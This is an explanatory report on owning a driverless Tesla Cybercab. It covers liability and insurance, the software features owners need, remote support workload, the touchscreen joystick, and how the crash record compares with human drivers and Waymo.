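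Compulsory insurance ensures that some money is available, but it does not determine who was at fault. A liability policy normally pays what the insured person legally owes to others, up to a limit. The minimum limit for an ordinary car in Texas is $30,000 for each injured person and $25,000 for property damage.

Drivers are usually liable for a crash because they were negligent, for example by looking at a phone. A Cybercab owner who looks at a phone is using the car as Tesla intended, but could still be negligent in other ways, such as by ignoring a warning about a blocked camera, skipping required maintenance, or sending the car out after Tesla had told owners not to.

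Under product liability law, a manufacturer is responsible for harm from a defective product, even if the injured person didn't buy it. To win a design defect claim in Texas, the injured person generally must prove that a safer alternative design was available. That might be fairly easy if Tesla had already written a better version of the software. But Tesla would hold much of the evidence, and an expert would have to explain it to a jury.

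These rules developed around human drivers, and courts have had few chances to apply them to driverless cars. Smatko (2026), in *Personal Injury Claims Involving Autonomous Vehicles in Florida*, found no reported Florida decision on an injury claim from a crash involving a fully autonomous vehicle.

Florida owners face a further risk because the state's courts have long held car owners liable for the negligence of anyone they allow to drive, even if the owner did nothing wrong. If a court treated the software as the driver, a Cybercab owner could be liable for its mistakes just by letting it drive. But a court might equally refuse to extend an old rule about lending cars to software that the owner can neither choose nor correct.

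### A scraped car in Austin

Suppose that someone in Austin is riding home in their own Cybercab. The software misjudges a gap and scrapes a neighbor's parked car, causing $6,000 of damage. The cameras were clean, the maintenance was up to date, and the owner was reading a book. (The amounts here are illustrative.)

The ordinary duties after a crash still apply in Texas. The act assigns them to the vehicle, to "a person on behalf of" the vehicle, or to any human driver. The owner was not driving, so the duty to identify the car to the neighbor may fall on Tesla's remote support. The owner should leave a note anyway. If the police write a ticket, it goes to the owner, but that does not prove the owner was careless.

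The neighbor then makes a claim on the owner's insurance. Such a claim is normally routine, because whoever drives into a parked car is almost always at fault. Here the insurer could reply that it owes nothing because its customer wasn't negligent, and that the neighbor should ask Tesla to pay. The neighbor could therefore get no money from the policy even if the Cybercab is fully insured.

The insurer might well pay anyway. Insurers often settle small claims because disputing them can easily cost more than the claim, in this case $6,000. It could then try to recover the money from Tesla. If the insurer refuses to pay, the neighbor can claim on their own collision coverage, if they have any, and their own insurer can pursue Tesla.

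Anyone who brings a claim against Tesla has to prove that the software was defective, which is rarely worthwhile for one scraped door. An insurer with 200 similar claims would have a much better reason to hire an expert, and might find a pattern that no single owner could see.

Now change one fact. The car had warned the owner that morning that a camera needed cleaning, and the owner ignored it. A jury might find the owner 20% responsible and Tesla 80%. Of the $6,000, the owner's share would be:

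0.20 × $6,000 = $1,200

Tesla would be responsible for the other $4,800. The owner's policy would normally cover the $1,200, because liability insurance is meant for carelessness. The neighbor might find it easier to get money from the careless owner's insurer than from the careful owner's.

The Cybercab is also scraped, and the repair costs $3,000. If the owner has collision coverage with a $1,000 deductible, the insurer pays $2,000 and the owner pays $1,000. Damage to a defective product itself is usually handled under the warranty rather than through a product-liability suit, so whether the owner can recover that $1,000 from Tesla depends mainly on the contract. The owner could face a ticket, a $1,000 bill and a higher premium despite having done nothing wrong.

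If the car had instead hit a pedestrian who needed $400,000 of treatment, a minimum policy would pay at most $30,000. The pedestrian's lawyer would pursue Tesla, and the claim would be large enough to pay for the experts. In Texas, claims from small crashes will probably go no further than the owner's insurer, while claims from the worst ones will reach Tesla.

The case against Tesla would be simplest if a Tesla employee had been steering the car remotely. Employers are generally responsible for their employees' careless driving at work, so nobody would have to prove that the software was defective.

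### Getting insurance

In November, Muller found it unclear which insurers would cover privately owned driverless cars. An insurer usually bases its price on the driver's age, record and address. Most of this is irrelevant for a Cybercab, and the insurer instead needs to know how often cars driven by Tesla's software crash in the part of Austin where the car will drive.

Tesla knows this better than anyone and already sells car insurance in Texas, so it would be an obvious company to offer a policy. But after a crash, Tesla would be both the owner's insurer and the company whose software might be to blame, so it would have little incentive to prove that the software was defective.

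Liability would be simpler if the maker accepted responsibility for its software's driving. Volvo's chief executive promised in 2015 that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Mercedes-Benz has said it takes responsibility for crashes its Level 3 system causes when the driver uses it properly. A similar clause in Tesla's contract would let the neighbor in Austin send the $6,000 bill directly to Tesla. The owner would still need insurance for their own mistakes, but it ought to be cheap.

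California comes closest to requiring something like this. To get a deployment permit, a maker must show that it can pay court judgments for injuries and damage that its vehicles cause. The California DMV requires this in addition to the owner's insurance. The proof matters less for Tesla, which can afford to pay, than for a start-up that one bad crash might bankrupt. But a claimant against Tesla has no quick way to establish that the company should pay.

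Texas law is also not entirely clear about how much insurance an owner needs. The 2025 act treats an automated vehicle as a ride-hailing driver for insurance purposes and does not expressly limit this to taxis. But the ride-hailing amounts apply to drivers working on a company's network, so a private trip probably needs only the ordinary minimum. An owner should get the insurer to confirm this in writing, because an uninsured Cybercab cannot legally drive itself on a Texas road, even on its first trip home.

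## What must the software do for an owner that it need not do for a fleet?

At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk said the company had not finished the software an individual needs to use a Cybercab "and not have it get stuck somewhere and be unable to rescue it" (quoted by Levin). He expected it in "a week or two", which would be between 10 and 17 December. No release had been reported by 5 December.

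When a Robotaxi gets stuck today, a Tesla employee drives it remotely, like a radio-controlled car, according to Musk's description in 凤凰网科技's *马斯克坦言无人驾驶出租车难题* (2026), a Chinese account of CNBC's reporting. Musk thought it would be dangerous to give everyone on the internet the same ability, so Tesla is building separate tools that will let owners free their own cars. He also said sales had been slow because of the missing steering wheel and pedals.

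Tesla's software can therefore be good enough to carry a taxi passenger but not ready for an owner, because employees in the taxi service deal with whatever the software can't.

### One day with a private Cybercab

Suppose an owner in Austin has a driveway at home and an office with an underground garage behind a gate, all well inside the operating area. (The day is invented.)

The owner starts by choosing a destination, which Robotaxi customers do in the phone app. An owner who goes to the same office every day will want to choose a particular entrance and then a particular parking space. Part of this software already exists. Since October 2025, drivers using FSD (Supervised) have been able to choose whether the car finishes in a driveway, in a garage or at the curb, but they are there to take over if it goes to the wrong place. The owner also needs a way to open the car and start a trip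 when their phone is dead.

Next, the software has to get the car out of the driveway. A taxi usually picks up its passenger on a street or in a parking lot, but a private car starts beside a house, perhaps with a bicycle behind it and a delivery van blocking half the exit. The owner would let the car drive over a corner of the lawn to get out, but the software can't take that into account unless Tesla gives the owner a way to enter that permission.

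A gate opener built into the software would save an owner from having to get out and enter a code at an office gate. The Cybercab's windows do not open fully, according to the Rider Guide, and Tesla designed the car to park itself if a passenger unbuckles or leaves a door open. An owner who gets out to reach the keypad will have to climb back in, buckle up and restart the trip before the gate closes. A gate opener matters less in a taxi, because the passenger can get out and walk through the gate.

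The garage is a harder problem because it may have no phone reception. A Cybercab with "connectivity or hardware issues" flashes its hazard lights rapidly and tries to pull over at the nearest safe place, according to a Tesla plan quoted in The Autopian's *The First Responder's Guide To The Tesla Cybercab Was Released*. Pulling over is sensible on a city street, but on a garage ramp it could block everyone behind. Tesla can keep its taxis out of underground garages, but for an owner who parks in one five days a week, the software has to treat the lost signal as normal and drive the last hundred yards while no one at Tesla can see the car.

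A private Cybercab then needs a legal parking space for eight hours, whereas a Robotaxi between rides roams its area or heads for a charging station or parking lot. If the city sweeps the street where the Cybercab is parked at noon, someone has to notice the sign. The owner can ride in the car to another space, but needs Tesla's permission to send it there empty.

The charge port is low on the rear bumper, so the software has to park the car at home with its tail within reach of the charging cable. The owner then plugs it in, which is simpler than charging in the fleet, where a robotaxi with a low battery drives itself to a charging station before it accepts another booking. The Autopian suspects that Tesla put the port low on the rear so that a machine could plug in the cable, which would be convenient for owners too.

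Cleaning the cabin should also be easier for an owner, who knows who made the mess. After each taxi ride, Tesla uses the cabin camera to check that the car is clean and that nobody has left anything behind. *Musk Says Passengers Do 'Unspeakable Things' In Tesla Cybercabs* (Pappas, 2026) describes the trouble of keeping cabins clean when no driver is watching. Musk raised the subject when replying to an investor who wanted to own a Cybercab, and warned that every kind of body fluid ends up on the seats.

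The car can't drive without its outside cameras. At least one side camera has a built-in washer, according to *Cybercab Features Revealed*, a post by the accessories seller Basenor. The climate system also keeps some air moving even when it appears to be off, to help keep the car's view clear. Bird droppings can still block a camera overnight. Tesla's subscription covers camera cleaning, but no Tesla employee will be at the owner's home to do it before a morning trip. The software should therefore check the cameras before the owner needs to leave, show which one is dirty, and check again once the owner has wiped it. Owners may also need Tesla's help to refill the washer fluid. Riders cannot open the hood, and even firefighters normally have to ask Tesla to open it remotely. If the filler is under the hood, owners will need a way to open it themselves.

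Some faults that are trivial for a taxi passenger are serious for an owner. Tesla tells riders who find a faulty seat belt to report it and request another ride. A private Cybercab will not start until its passengers have buckled up, so an owner with a broken buckle may be stuck at home until someone repairs it.

Software updates raise the same difficulty. Tesla can update a taxi at a quiet hour and send a different car if the installation fails. A Model Y owner can often still drive by hand if an FSD update fails. A Cybercab owner has neither fallback, so the car needs to keep its previous software version and return to it automatically if an update fails, unless Tesla has found that version unsafe.

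The software has to do more when the car comes home than when it leaves in the morning. A taxi can drive away once its passenger gets out, but an owner's car has to park without blocking the sidewalk, perhaps in a garage designed for cars that people steer. If it stops three feet short of the garage, the owner of a Tesla with a steering wheel can move it in a few seconds, but a Cybercab owner has to call Tesla unless the new tools can move the car.

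### When something goes wrong

The safe stop required at Level 4 protects the passengers and other traffic, but it may leave the car miles from home. In the taxi service, Tesla can send the passenger another car and deal with the stranded one later. An owner has to find another way home and then retrieve the car.

In the mildest kind of failure, the car stops because the software can't find a way through a street full of cones or past a truck that may or may not be parked. In a fleet, a remote employee can look through the cameras and tell the car to continue, or drive it past the obstacle. Tesla has not described what its tools for owners will do, but it has two obvious options. One is to let the owner give an instruction, such as "back up ten feet", while the software steers and avoids obstacles. The other is to give the owner direct control, perhaps only from inside the car or a few steps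 away. The first option is safer and would usually be enough, unless the software itself has failed. Tesla already has some experience with direct control, because its Summon feature moves an ordinary Tesla slowly while the owner holds a button on a phone.

If the car loses its connection, it tries to pull over, as it does in the garage. The remote employee can then neither see through its cameras nor drive it, so someone has to go to the car. This is the best argument for giving owners a tool that works without the internet, because without one, an owner sitting in the car could do no more than a taxi passenger.

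A blocked camera can cause the same kind of stop. If the camera is muddy and the owner is on board, wiping it may be enough, provided that the car detects the camera is clear and starts again. An empty car has to wait for someone to come and clean the camera.

When a police car follows with its lights and siren on, the Cybercab is designed to pull over at the first safe place, which may take some time on a highway, while trying not to block private driveways. The software can also follow a path of cones and respond to clear hand signals from police and firefighters. Officers can speak to Tesla's staff through the car's outside speakers or call a dedicated number. In the Model Y fleet, only Tesla may turn autonomous mode back on. If the same rule applies to private cars, an owner may have to wait for Tesla to do this after the officer has finished.

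Flooding is probably the failure that differs most between a taxi and a private car. The Cybercab has 5.7 inches of ground clearance. Tesla rules out driverless trips through floods or heavy rain in its Model Y taxis, and would presumably do the same for the Cybercab. Tesla can move a fleet to higher ground before a storm, but a private car stays wherever its owner left it. A Cybercab owner in Tampa who wants to drive inland ahead of a hurricane can only go as far as the edge of the operating area, unlike the owner of an ordinary car, and has to leave before the rain becomes too heavy for the software. The software should therefore warn owners hours ahead, while the car can still move. Tesla advises storing a flooded car at least 50 feet from buildings and other vehicles, because the battery may catch fire even after the water drains.

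After a crash, the Cybercab is designed to stop, park and disable autonomous mode where possible. It unlocks the doors, flashes the hazard lights and opens a voice line to Tesla's support staff, who can call 911. If the airbags have gone off, it also lowers the windows. These steps suit an owner as well as a taxi passenger, though some depend on the low-voltage electrical system, which the crash may have knocked out. After a minor scrape, most drivers would exchange details and drive home, but a Cybercab owner would first need Tesla to inspect the car, probably through the car's cameras, and decide that it can still drive itself safely. If Tesla decided it couldn't, the owner would need a tow.

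An empty battery should be the rarest of these failures, because the software can refuse any trip it can't finish with some charge to spare. If the battery does run flat, jumper cables won't be much help, because the Cybercab's low-voltage system runs at 48 volts and Tesla warns that a 12-volt supply will not work.

### What the rider can do

The Rider Guide gives a passenger four ways to respond to trouble.

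| Control | When to use it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Pull Over, on the touchscreen or in the app | The rider wants to get out and is not in immediate danger | The car stops at the side of the road as soon as it safely can |
| Stop button, between the ceiling lights | Emergencies only | The car pulls over, ends the ride and connects the rider to support |
| Support, by touchscreen or phone | Any problem with the ride | An employee talks with the rider and may look through the cabin camera |
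| Door lever, pulled all the way up | Imminent danger, or the car has not stopped after a request | The door releases, and the car normally stops in its lane |

Tesla tells riders to call 911 in an emergency before they call support. Passengers normally open the door with a lever, and a light pull on it does not stop a moving car. If the car has no power, pulling the lever all the way up still opens the door, but the window may shatter, so Tesla advises turning away from the glass.

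Each of these controls either stops the car or calls for help, and none can move it. That is reasonable for a taxi passenger, who can walk away from a Robotaxi at the side of the road. An owner whose Cybercab stops across a railroad crossing should also get out and walk away, but will want to know who will move the car.

### Moving a car that won't drive

For now, a stranded Cybercab needs Tesla, the emergency services or a tow truck to recover it. A single recovery can involve the passenger, Tesla's remote staff, the 911 dispatcher, the police or fire department, roadside assistance and the towing company, according to the trade publisher MarketScale. The driver of a conventional car can often handle the recovery alone.

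If Tesla can't move the car remotely and the onboard controls don't work, responders may be able to push it clear, as Gizmodo's *First Responders May Have to Push Tesla's Cybercabs* reports. They steer it by turning the front tires by hand.

The car needs low-voltage power to come out of Park before anyone can push it. Pushing it in the wrong gear can overheat the motor, and the parking brake comes on if it rolls faster than 5 miles per hour. Tesla allows pushing only for a very short distance, to clear a road. It also asks the responders who do it to be in uniform and ready to show identification to a camera on the side of the car, so an owner doesn't qualify.

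For any longer distance, the car has to travel with all four wheels off the ground, because its motor can generate power when the wheels spin. Tesla's *Cybercab Rescue Sheet* tells crews to use a flatbed truck. The tow strap is behind the front license plate. Before starting, the crew should ask Tesla to confirm that it has immobilized the car. Someone whose car dies in a low underground garage should check whether a flatbed fits through the entrance.

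### The joystick on the touchscreen

A few days after the Austin launch, two riders found a manual control in their Cybercabs. Matthew Skrzypczak posted a video on 7 September that showed a virtual joystick on the central touchscreen, and David Moss described something similar the next day. Both tried to drive, but neither could move the car, according to Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* (2026). Judging by the layout, dragging a finger up or down moves the car forward or back, and dragging it sideways steers. Other buttons stop the car and sound the horn.

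The screen seems to be left over from use by Tesla's staff. Some of the side-camera pictures in Skrzypczak's video had frozen on an earlier stop at a Supercharger, one of Tesla's fast-charging stations. EVwire's *Here is the virtual joystick on Cybercab's screen* (2026) concludes that an employee had probably used the joystick to reposition the car there. Tesla had not publicly discussed the screen when TechSpot's *Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals* (2026) described it two days later. The idea of moving the car manually is older than the production model. *Tesla Robotaxi can be moved manually with a gamepad* (Zlatev, 2024) reported on a handheld controller that could move the Cybercab.

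Under Tesla's plan, quoted in SchwarzTech's *Don't Get in a Crash in a Cybercab*, police and firefighters may use the car's onboard controls, presumably this joystick, only after a Tesla representative has checked their identification through the camera and granted access. Tesla's published instructions give ordinary riders no such access, and Tesla has not announced whether owners will get it.

No published document states a speed limit for the joystick. McDee (2026), in *Tesla’s steering wheel-less Cybercab has a secret*, writes of creeping along "at walking speed", but he is describing how people would use it. The 5-mile-per-hour limit in Tesla's guide applies when people are pushing the car.

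McDee thinks that steering a car through a touchscreen would be "a catastrophe waiting to happen", and in traffic he is surely right. A steering wheel pushes back and returns toward the center when the driver loosens their grip, and a brake pedal lets the driver feel how hard they are pressing. A touchscreen gives no such feedback, so the driver has to keep glancing down to see where their finger is. At 30 miles per hour, the car travels 22 feet during a half-second glance. Skrzypczak's frozen cameras suggest a worse danger, because a driver who trusted that screen would have been steering by pictures of a different parking lot.

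These objections matter much less at two miles per hour in an empty driveway. With a low speed limit, and with the software still braking for obstacles, a joystick could work well for the last three feet into a garage, but it would not be suitable for driving home from the office.

Steering the car from a screen would also not help some of the people who stand to gain most from a Cybercab. A blind owner can't see the screen to steer around a van, and an owner who has been drinking shouldn't try. Tesla will have to keep rescuing these owners remotely, however good its tools become.

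### How far can remote support go?

Tesla employs remote operators in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, and none outside the United States, according to a February filing with California's regulators that DSHR's Blog (2026) discusses. They can talk to a passenger, look through the cameras and drive a stuck car, but they can't wipe a lens, replace a tire or plug in a cable. They also need a good connection, because video delay makes remote driving dangerous above low speeds.

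More cars also need more staff. Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports that Tesla now has more than 1,000 Cybercabs in Texas. Suppose that 1,000 are driving at the same time, that each needs help once every 20 hours of driving, and that each rescue takes an employee six minutes. (The rates are illustrative, not Tesla's.)

1,000 ÷ 20 = 50 requests an hour

50 × 6 minutes = 300 minutes of work an hour

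That would keep five people busy without a break. But requests arrive unevenly, so with only five people on duty the queue would keep growing. If requests come at random and ten people are on duty, about 4% of cars would have to wait, according to the formula that call centers use for staffing. Filling ten posts around the clock takes 210 eight-hour shifts a week, or about 42 full-time employees.

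With 10,000 cars on the road, Tesla would need about 64 people on duty for equally prompt service. Large teams handle uneven demand better, so ten times as many cars need only about six times as many people. This saving shrinks as the fleet grows. With a million cars on the road at once, the work alone would occupy 5,000 people. Tesla could avoid much of this work by making the software need help less often, since halving the requests halves the work.

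Private cars would add little work at first, because they spend most of the day parked. If 1,000 owners each rode for an hour a day, they would make about 50 requests for help a day. At six minutes each, those would take five hours. Each owner would need help about once every three weeks, which is tolerable if it takes minutes rather than an afternoon.

Tesla could therefore support the few private Cybercabs it plans to sell in December much as it supports its taxis, even if the tools for owners arrive late. A handful of buyers in Austin would add little work for a support operation that already covers hundreds of cars. But Tesla may not want to do this, since Musk called the unfinished software necessary.

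Averages are less useful when many cars get stuck at once. If 100 of the 1,000 cars in the example requested help in the same minute, ten employees would need an hour to clear the queue. Waymo had a similar problem in December 2025, when a blackout in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some requested confirmation from staff that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that staff replied late, and cars blocked streets while they waited. In its February filing, Tesla cited the blackout as an argument against Waymo's fully driverless system, but Tesla's own driverless cars could have the same problem.

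An owner in the car could answer some of these requests without waiting for an employee. But an owner who has to judge whether a dark intersection is safe to cross is doing part of the driving. Tesla would do better to limit the owner's tools to slow maneuvers away from traffic and leave decisions at intersections to the software or its own trained staff.

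## How safe is Tesla's driverless software so far?

A Cybercab has no steering wheel, so its owner relies entirely on Tesla's software, and the software's crash record matters more to them than to the owner of a Tesla they can steer. Through September 2026, Tesla's driverless cars had 24 reported crashes, most of them apparently minor, in nearly 2 million miles. That is enough driving to make a very high rate of serious crashes unlikely, but far too little to show whether the software is less likely than a human driver to cause a fatal crash.

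### Ten million miles of what?

On 2 December, Tesla announced that its Robotaxis had driven more than 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not make clear whether the total includes supervised trips or testing before paid rides began. In China, Tesla used a seemingly more definite term for the miles, *wuren jiashi*, literally "driving with no person", according to 每日经济新闻's *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务累计里程已超1000万英里* (2026), but Chinese speakers also use the term loosely for self-driving in general.

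Tesla's earlier totals counted only unsupervised miles, reaching 380,000 on 22 July, 1 million on 3 September and nearly 2 million at the end of September. If the new total of 10 million continues that series, the fleet drove 8 million unsupervised miles in 63 days, or about 127,000 a day. That average is believable because it falls between the two rates in 凤凰网's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026), which puts the pace in early December at about 230,400 miles a day, nearly three times the pace six weeks earlier. Most of the cars are also in Texas and Florida, where Tesla has stopped using safety drivers. Most of the 10 million miles were therefore probably unsupervised, but Tesla has not published the split.

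Dow (2026), in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, takes "unsupervised" to exclude remote driving, but it is unclear whether Tesla leaves out the miles its employees drive remotely. When Tesla began moving monitors out of the front seat in January, it first put them in a following car, so someone may have been watching during some of the earliest "unsupervised" miles.

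Tesla has not published a separate mileage for the Cybercab. The fleet has driven about 9 million miles since Cybercab rides began, and Cybercabs grew from a small share of its cars to about 40% by mid-November. If each Cybercab drives as much as a Model Y, Cybercabs have probably covered 2 to 4 million of those miles.

Kothari used a crowdsourced tracker to estimate that the whole fleet has more than 1,300 cars. Tesla said in October that it had more than 300 Cybercabs in service in Austin.

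### What the crash reports show

NHTSA requires carmakers to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) covers the early reports, from when the service had only a small fleet with safety monitors. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 43 crashes from July 2025 to September 2026, 19 with a monitor in the car and 24 without.

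The driverless crashes began in May. There were three a month through July, then nine in August and six in September. Motorhead calls this a surge and a sign that the software is getting worse, but the fleet's mileage was growing even faster. Tesla's driverless cars had covered roughly half a million miles by the end of July (an estimate from the published totals), so the rates are:

Through July: 500,000 ÷ 9 ≈ one crash per 56,000 miles

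August and September: 1,500,000 ÷ 15 = one crash per 100,000 miles

The software may have improved, but with so few crashes, chance alone could easily produce a difference of this size. Late reports could also raise September's count. Over the whole period, the rate is about one crash per 83,000 miles, with a 95% range from one per 56,000 to one per 130,000.

Few of these crashes seem to have injured anyone. Motorhead counts one driverless crash that led to a hospital visit. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* summarizes a report of what may be the same crash. In September, a driverless Model Y in Dallas drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 miles per hour, and one of its two riders later said they had sought medical care.

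In its own Robotaxi safety report, which covers 22 January to 18 October, Tesla claims that the service caused no injuries, set off no airbags and hit no pedestrians or cyclists, according to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026). The Dallas crash doesn't necessarily contradict this, because Tesla may not accept that its car caused an injury, or that anyone was injured.

*Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) attributes the July claim of "zero notable incidents" to Tesla's AI chief. By then Tesla's driverless cars had been in at least six crashes that the company had to report, so "notable" must mean something worse than "reportable". The claim was about driving without monitors on board. Dow counters it with at least 17 incidents in government documents as of May, but nearly all of those must have happened with monitors, because Motorhead dates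 the first driverless crash to May.

### The Cybercab's eight crashes

*Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight Cybercab crashes in NHTSA's data. Four involved driverless cars in Austin. The other four involved test cars with steering wheels and human drivers, in Austin, Tampa, Philadelphia and Lehi, Utah.

The four driverless crashes happened at low speed. One Cybercab appears to have hit a pothole at 5 miles per hour, and another crossed a sidewalk and drove off the curb at 3 miles per hour. Other drivers hit the remaining two, one in a parking lot and one from behind in traffic. The fastest of all eight crashes, at 53 miles per hour, happened in Florida in a car with a test driver.

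Published accounts of the injuries differ. Loynds mentions a 5-mile-per-hour crash in Austin that led to a hospital visit but doesn't make clear whether the car had a driver. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, both of the Cybercab's injury crashes happened during tests with drivers. Webtekno is probably right, because Motorhead finds only one driverless crash with a hospital visit, and the Dallas Model Y crash would account for it.

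Eight crashes are too few to compare the safety of the Cybercab with that of the Model Y, especially without the mileage for either. The car that crossed a sidewalk is still a concern. Nobody was hurt, but a person could have been standing there, and even at 3 miles per hour a car could injure a toddler.

### When a Tesla employee was driving

In five of the 43 crashes, three of them since Tesla began removing monitors in January, a Tesla employee was driving the car remotely. In four of the five, according to Motorhead, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the employee took over. Tesla nevertheless told NHTSA that its driving system was engaged in all five, and in two it left the remote operator out of the form's driver field.

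In one of the earlier cases, in July 2025, a safety monitor in Austin asked for help, and a remote operator took over, sped up, drove onto the curb and hit a metal fence, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

Blaming the self-driving software for steering into that fence would be unfair, but leaving such crashes out of its record would make it look better than it is, because an employee usually takes over after the software has failed to get through. A fair record would list both the crash and the failure that led to it.

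These cases are also relevant to Tesla's plan to let owners free their own stuck cars. Tesla's staff do this as their job and have still hit things at low speed. Owners would have much less practice, though they would see the curb directly instead of through delayed video.

The public knows about these crashes only because Tesla this year stopped redacting its accounts of them, which it had asked NHTSA to keep confidential as business information. The reported severity of a crash can also change. Tesla first reported a 2-mile-per-hour collision with an SUV in July 2025 as property damage only, then amended the report to show that the crash had put someone in the hospital, according to Fortune (2026).

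Tesla still does not publish how often remote staff take over, which would be one of the most useful numbers for a prospective owner. Three crashes would suggest that remote driving is dangerous if staff rarely do it, but not if they do it thousands of times a week.

### Does the software crash more often than people do?

Critics have mostly compared Robotaxi with Tesla's own benchmark for human drivers, which is one minor collision every 229,000 miles and one major collision every 699,000. TechRadar's *Tesla hails the arrival of its first Cybercab* reports that the service had recorded 14 crashes by February, an average of one every 57,000 miles. That is about four times the human rate of minor collisions, and the monitors in the cars had presumably prevented other crashes.

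The driverless cars have crashed once per 83,000 miles, about 2.8 times as often as the human benchmark, but the two rates don't count the same events. Robotaxi's reports include contact with an SUV at 0.4 miles per hour and crashes in which another driver hit the Robotaxi. People usually don't report contact as minor as nudging a dumpster. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have about nine minor collisions in nearly 2 million miles, so Tesla would match them if 15 of its 24 crashes were too trivial to have been counted against a human.

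The choice of human benchmark matters as much. TechSpot puts human drivers at one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, or about one per 200,000 miles when unreported crashes are included. Tesla's driverless cars crash six times as often as people by the first figure and 2.4 times as often by the second. Neither figure covers the same streets at the same hours as Tesla's cars, and city driving has more obstacles than highway driving.

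Serious crashes are a better comparison, because a deployed airbag is hard to overlook. If Tesla's "major collision" roughly means one that sets off an airbag, human drivers would have had about three in 2 million miles, while Tesla reports none. A fleet that drove only as well as human drivers would have about a 6% chance of getting that far without one. This is decent evidence in Tesla's favor, but its cars mostly kept to low-speed routes, where a collision is less likely to set off an airbag.

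### The comparison with Waymo

Waymo had driven more than 200 million autonomous miles by August, 20 times Tesla's December total. It would be natural to expect far fewer crash reports per mile from such an experienced company, but the raw counts do not show this. Motorhead finds more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox together since 2021:

200,000,000 ÷ 2,700 ≈ one report per 74,000 miles

That is slightly worse than Tesla's one per 83,000, but the calculation is too crude to show that Tesla is safer. It includes Zoox's crashes but not its miles, and some of the reports probably concern test cars with drivers. It does suggest that most reported crashes are minor, and that only the serious ones can distinguish a good driverless car from a bad one.

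Waymo has far more safety evidence than Tesla. In a peer-reviewed 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles, Waymo's researchers estimated that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. The researchers were Waymo employees, but they tried to make the comparison fair by choosing outcomes that people also report and adjusting for where the cars drove.

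Tesla could not yet run a convincing version of that study. Human drivers would have so few serious-injury crashes in 2 million miles that a perfect record would hardly differ from an average one. The two fleets also drive in different places, and Tesla's first year of data comes from cars with monitors. Tesla could make the comparison easier by publishing its miles by city, month and model, which would take little effort.

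### How many miles would be enough?

Suppose that fatal crashes happen at random, at an average rate of *r* per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is then:

e^(−rn)

If a fleet has *r* fatal crashes per mile on average, its chance of driving *n* miles without one falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So if a fleet drives *n* miles without a fatal crash, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. At any higher rate, the chance of at least one fatal crash over those miles would have been more than 95%.

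Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive this far without a death:

3 ÷ (1.2 ÷ 100,000,000) = 250 million miles

If Tesla's software had driven 10 million miles without a human driver and without a death, the upper limit on its death rate would be 30 per 100 million miles, or 25 times the human rate. Software with ten times the average driver's death rate would still have a 30% chance of covering 10 million miles without a death.

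The same calculation is much kinder to Tesla for less serious crashes. The table uses Tesla's benchmarks for collisions.

| Outcome | Human rate | Expected in 10 million miles at that rate | Miles without one needed to show a rate no higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor collision | One per 229,000 miles | 44 | About 690,000 |
| Major collision | One per 699,000 miles | 14 | About 2.1 million |
| Death | 1.2 per 100 million miles | 0.12 | 250 million |

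Ten million miles of driving is plenty to estimate how often a company's cars have minor collisions, and it provides a useful amount of data on major ones.

At December's pace, Tesla would need almost three more years to reach 250 million miles, though it will probably get there sooner because the pace has been rising quickly. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, with a 5% chance of none. Tesla would have to be considerably safer than people to have a good chance of driving that far without a death. If someone did die, perhaps because a drunk driver hit a stationary Cybercab, the fleet would need to drive even further to pass the test.

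The calculation also assumes that the software and operating conditions were the same for all the miles, but Tesla keeps changing both. It has added new cities, and riders can now use Robotaxi around the clock, although Loynds reports that the Cybercab service in Austin once stopped at 11 p.m. In early December Tesla enlarged its Austin area by 56%, to 689 square miles, though enthusiasts found that the cars do not accept trips everywhere inside it. Miles driven in central Austin in the afternoon are weak evidence of how safely the cars drive in a suburb at midnight, and a major software update can make older miles less relevant everywhere.

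### What NHTSA is investigating

The only NHTSA case found on how Robotaxis themselves drive concerns alleged speeding in school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records a petition, received on 23 September, alleging that driverless Model Ys and Cybercabs exceed the posted limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied links to three videos. NHTSA opened a review on 9 October, covering an estimated 1,000 cars, and listed no crashes or injuries. Granting the petition would lead to a full investigation, but NHTSA has not yet decided whether to do so.

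Speeding past a school would be a serious fault even without a crash, because the lower limit is there to protect children who run into the road. If the software is misreading signs or timetables, this should be one of the easier faults to fix. The agency's separate inquiry into the Cybercab's certification concerns the car's equipment.

NHTSA had three other investigations open in September, according to Condon, all involving the driver-assistance software in customers' cars. One concerned crashes in poor visibility, such as fog or sun glare, including a crash that killed a pedestrian. Another covered dozens of cases in which Teslas ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. In the third, the agency was asking why Tesla apparently reported crashes late.

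The visibility investigation matters most to a Cybercab buyer. A Cybercab also relies on cameras alone, and glare from low sun can impair them on a commute well inside the operating area. An attentive driver in a customer's Model Y may notice that the software has missed something, but the Cybercab's software has to detect by itself when visibility is too poor, and slow down or stop.

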